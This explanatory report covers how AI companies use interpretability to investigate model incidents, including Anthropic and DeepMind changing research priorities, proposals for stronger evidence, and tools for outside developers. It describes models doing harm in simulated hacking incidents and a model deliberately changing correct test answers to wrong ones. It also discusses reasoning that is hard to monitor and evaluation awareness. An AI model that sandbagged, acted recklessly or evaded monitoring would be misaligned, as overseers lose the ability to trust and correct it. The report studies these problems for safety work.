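SC Media reports that Anthropic searched its reinforcement learning for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no definitive answer. The company also developed three new pre-release tests. In one, the model faces an impossible hacking challenge on a deliberately misconfigured system, where it can succeed only by doing harm on a simulated "real" internet. The new tests are a clearly documented change, but the incidents alone were reason enough to add them. More recent models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved better in the reruns, though nobody has shown which change in training was responsible.

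### Why two interpretability teams changed direction

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now gives much more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in what it writes and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research.

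Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who reads only the text can miss more when a model can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an earlier study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, in which a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five of them and deliberately changed two to wrong answers. The reasoning revealed what the model had done in that case, but other passages were difficult to interpret because the model used words such as "watchers" and "marinade" in strange ways.

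Lindsey's other main reason is that companies have more incidents to explain. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and which parts of the situation influenced it. He says his team has put a lot of effort into investigating the cybersecurity incidents. Much of the published evidence on them comes from reruns, so the team's skill in designing experiments may have contributed as much as its tools for reading activations.

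Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe. It chooses problems it is especially well suited to and measures its progress on tasks with testable results, so it can find out when a method isn't helping, as it did with SAEs.

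The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's work influenced DeepMind's. Nanda, at DeepMind, lists Anthropic's investigation of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the cases that shaped his thinking. The teams' starting assumptions also differ somewhat. DeepMind advises trying the simplest method first, which often means reading what the model wrote, as with Gemini and the shutdown script. Lindsey, at Anthropic, expects reading the model's text to work less well as models write down less of their reasoning. If he is right, the simplest method that works will more often be one that examines the model's internals.

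OpenAI's study of the "toxic persona" shows how a developer could monitor fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI changed a released model as a result. Goodfire's work on Ai2's Olmo models is a better-documented example of repairing a model, though Goodfire did it as an outside company.

### How company accounts could become stronger evidence

Anthropic chose which transcripts to describe in its system card, and writes that they are a few examples out of many more. These examples show what a method can find, but not how often it finds something useful. A scan that exposed three bugs after a day of reading would be well worth running, but it might not be if developers had to follow months of false leads to find them.

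Companies also have an interest in how the public understands their models. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work. One is about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the hacking incidents on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals. Calvin says the company later backed away from this explanation. Its September assessment attributed the harmful actions mainly to biased reasoning and recklessness. Revising an explanation after further investigation is reasonable, but this case shows that a company's first account may change.

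To show how well a feature scan works, a company could publish how many transcripts it flagged, how many of those contained a real fault and how many known faults it missed. The company could also give the same transcripts to an AI reader without access to activations. Suppose the transcripts contain 50 faults, of which the reader finds 40 and the scan finds 30. If both find 22 of the same faults, the scan adds 8 that the reader missed, and that number would be far more useful to another developer than three striking examples.

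Companies could also report what they changed after each finding and test the model again. For the missing deletion tool, Anthropic could train one copy of the model with the bug and another without it, and compare them to see whether rewarding an action that the model represents as wrong makes it ignore other restrictions more often. This would cost more than fixing the bug, so a company might do it only for a few important cases.

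Outside investigators would also help. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic says METR will have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. To check a claim about activations, investigators would also need to run the internal readouts themselves or choose which transcripts the company runs them on.

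### Developers outside the large AI companies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed people at about 30 organisations. They found that most explanations in use were for engineers debugging a model, not for the people affected by its decisions. The interviews could not show how often these explanations led to a successful repair.

Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked what such developers still lack. They recruited widely and received 228 responses to their sign-up survey, but many were invalid, and they had completed only four interviews when they wrote the paper. All four interviewees were academic researchers, although one had also worked in industry. Their answers are useful examples, but they can't represent developers in general.

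The interviewees found many faults in the data and often used very basic methods, such as printing out intermediate values. One developer's model was especially inaccurate on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so the developer found datasets with more of those names and retrained the model. The same developer uses scripts to record the details of every failure in a table. A well-organised list of errors can evidently help developers fix a model without looking inside the network.

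For harder faults, Zohra and Johnson conclude that current tools often show that something is wrong without explaining why. They imagine an engineer whose document classifier has become less accurate. The attribution method SHAP gives inconsistent scores, and another tool warns that the data has changed. Neither result gives the engineer a specific hypothesis to test, so the engineer still spends weeks adjusting settings and retraining.

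One interviewee wanted tools to suggest a next step, such as lowering the learning rate when the loss on test data keeps rising. Others doubted that one tool could do everything, because a tool that does more depends on more assumptions about the developer's project. They preferred separate tools they could adapt.

Another obstacle is a lack of expertise. One interviewee complained that a testing tool's documentation was full of its own jargon, and another said that tutorials teach people how to build a model but not what might go wrong. Methods that read activations require even more knowledge. For example, researchers found that strengthening the feature for unsafe code and suppressing it both reduced the same behaviour, which a developer who had read only the feature's label would not have expected.

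Cost depends heavily on the method. At $3 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning for the NLA on Gemma-3-27B would cost about $1,700 for one layer, which many companies could afford but a student might not. A probe costs far less, although someone has to collect good examples for it. Staff time may be the larger expense, since people still have to check the method's results.

Developers who have a model's weights can use a growing number of free tools. Anthropic has released code for NLAs and a demonstration on several open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released code for their J++ lens, ready-made lenses, and a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. A developer who uses one of these models may not need to train anything before starting to examine its internals.

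Developers who can reach a model such as Claude only through its maker's servers see its text but not its activations. Studying an open model may suggest hypotheses about the closed one, but the two can represent the same thing differently. akulakov describes the pipelines that read a model's internals as research tools rather than products, and advises developers for now to audit what a model did instead of relying on its explanation. Developers can also rerun a failed task with one part of the prompt changed. Anthropic used a similar method to find that a direct warning stopped the PyPI attack.
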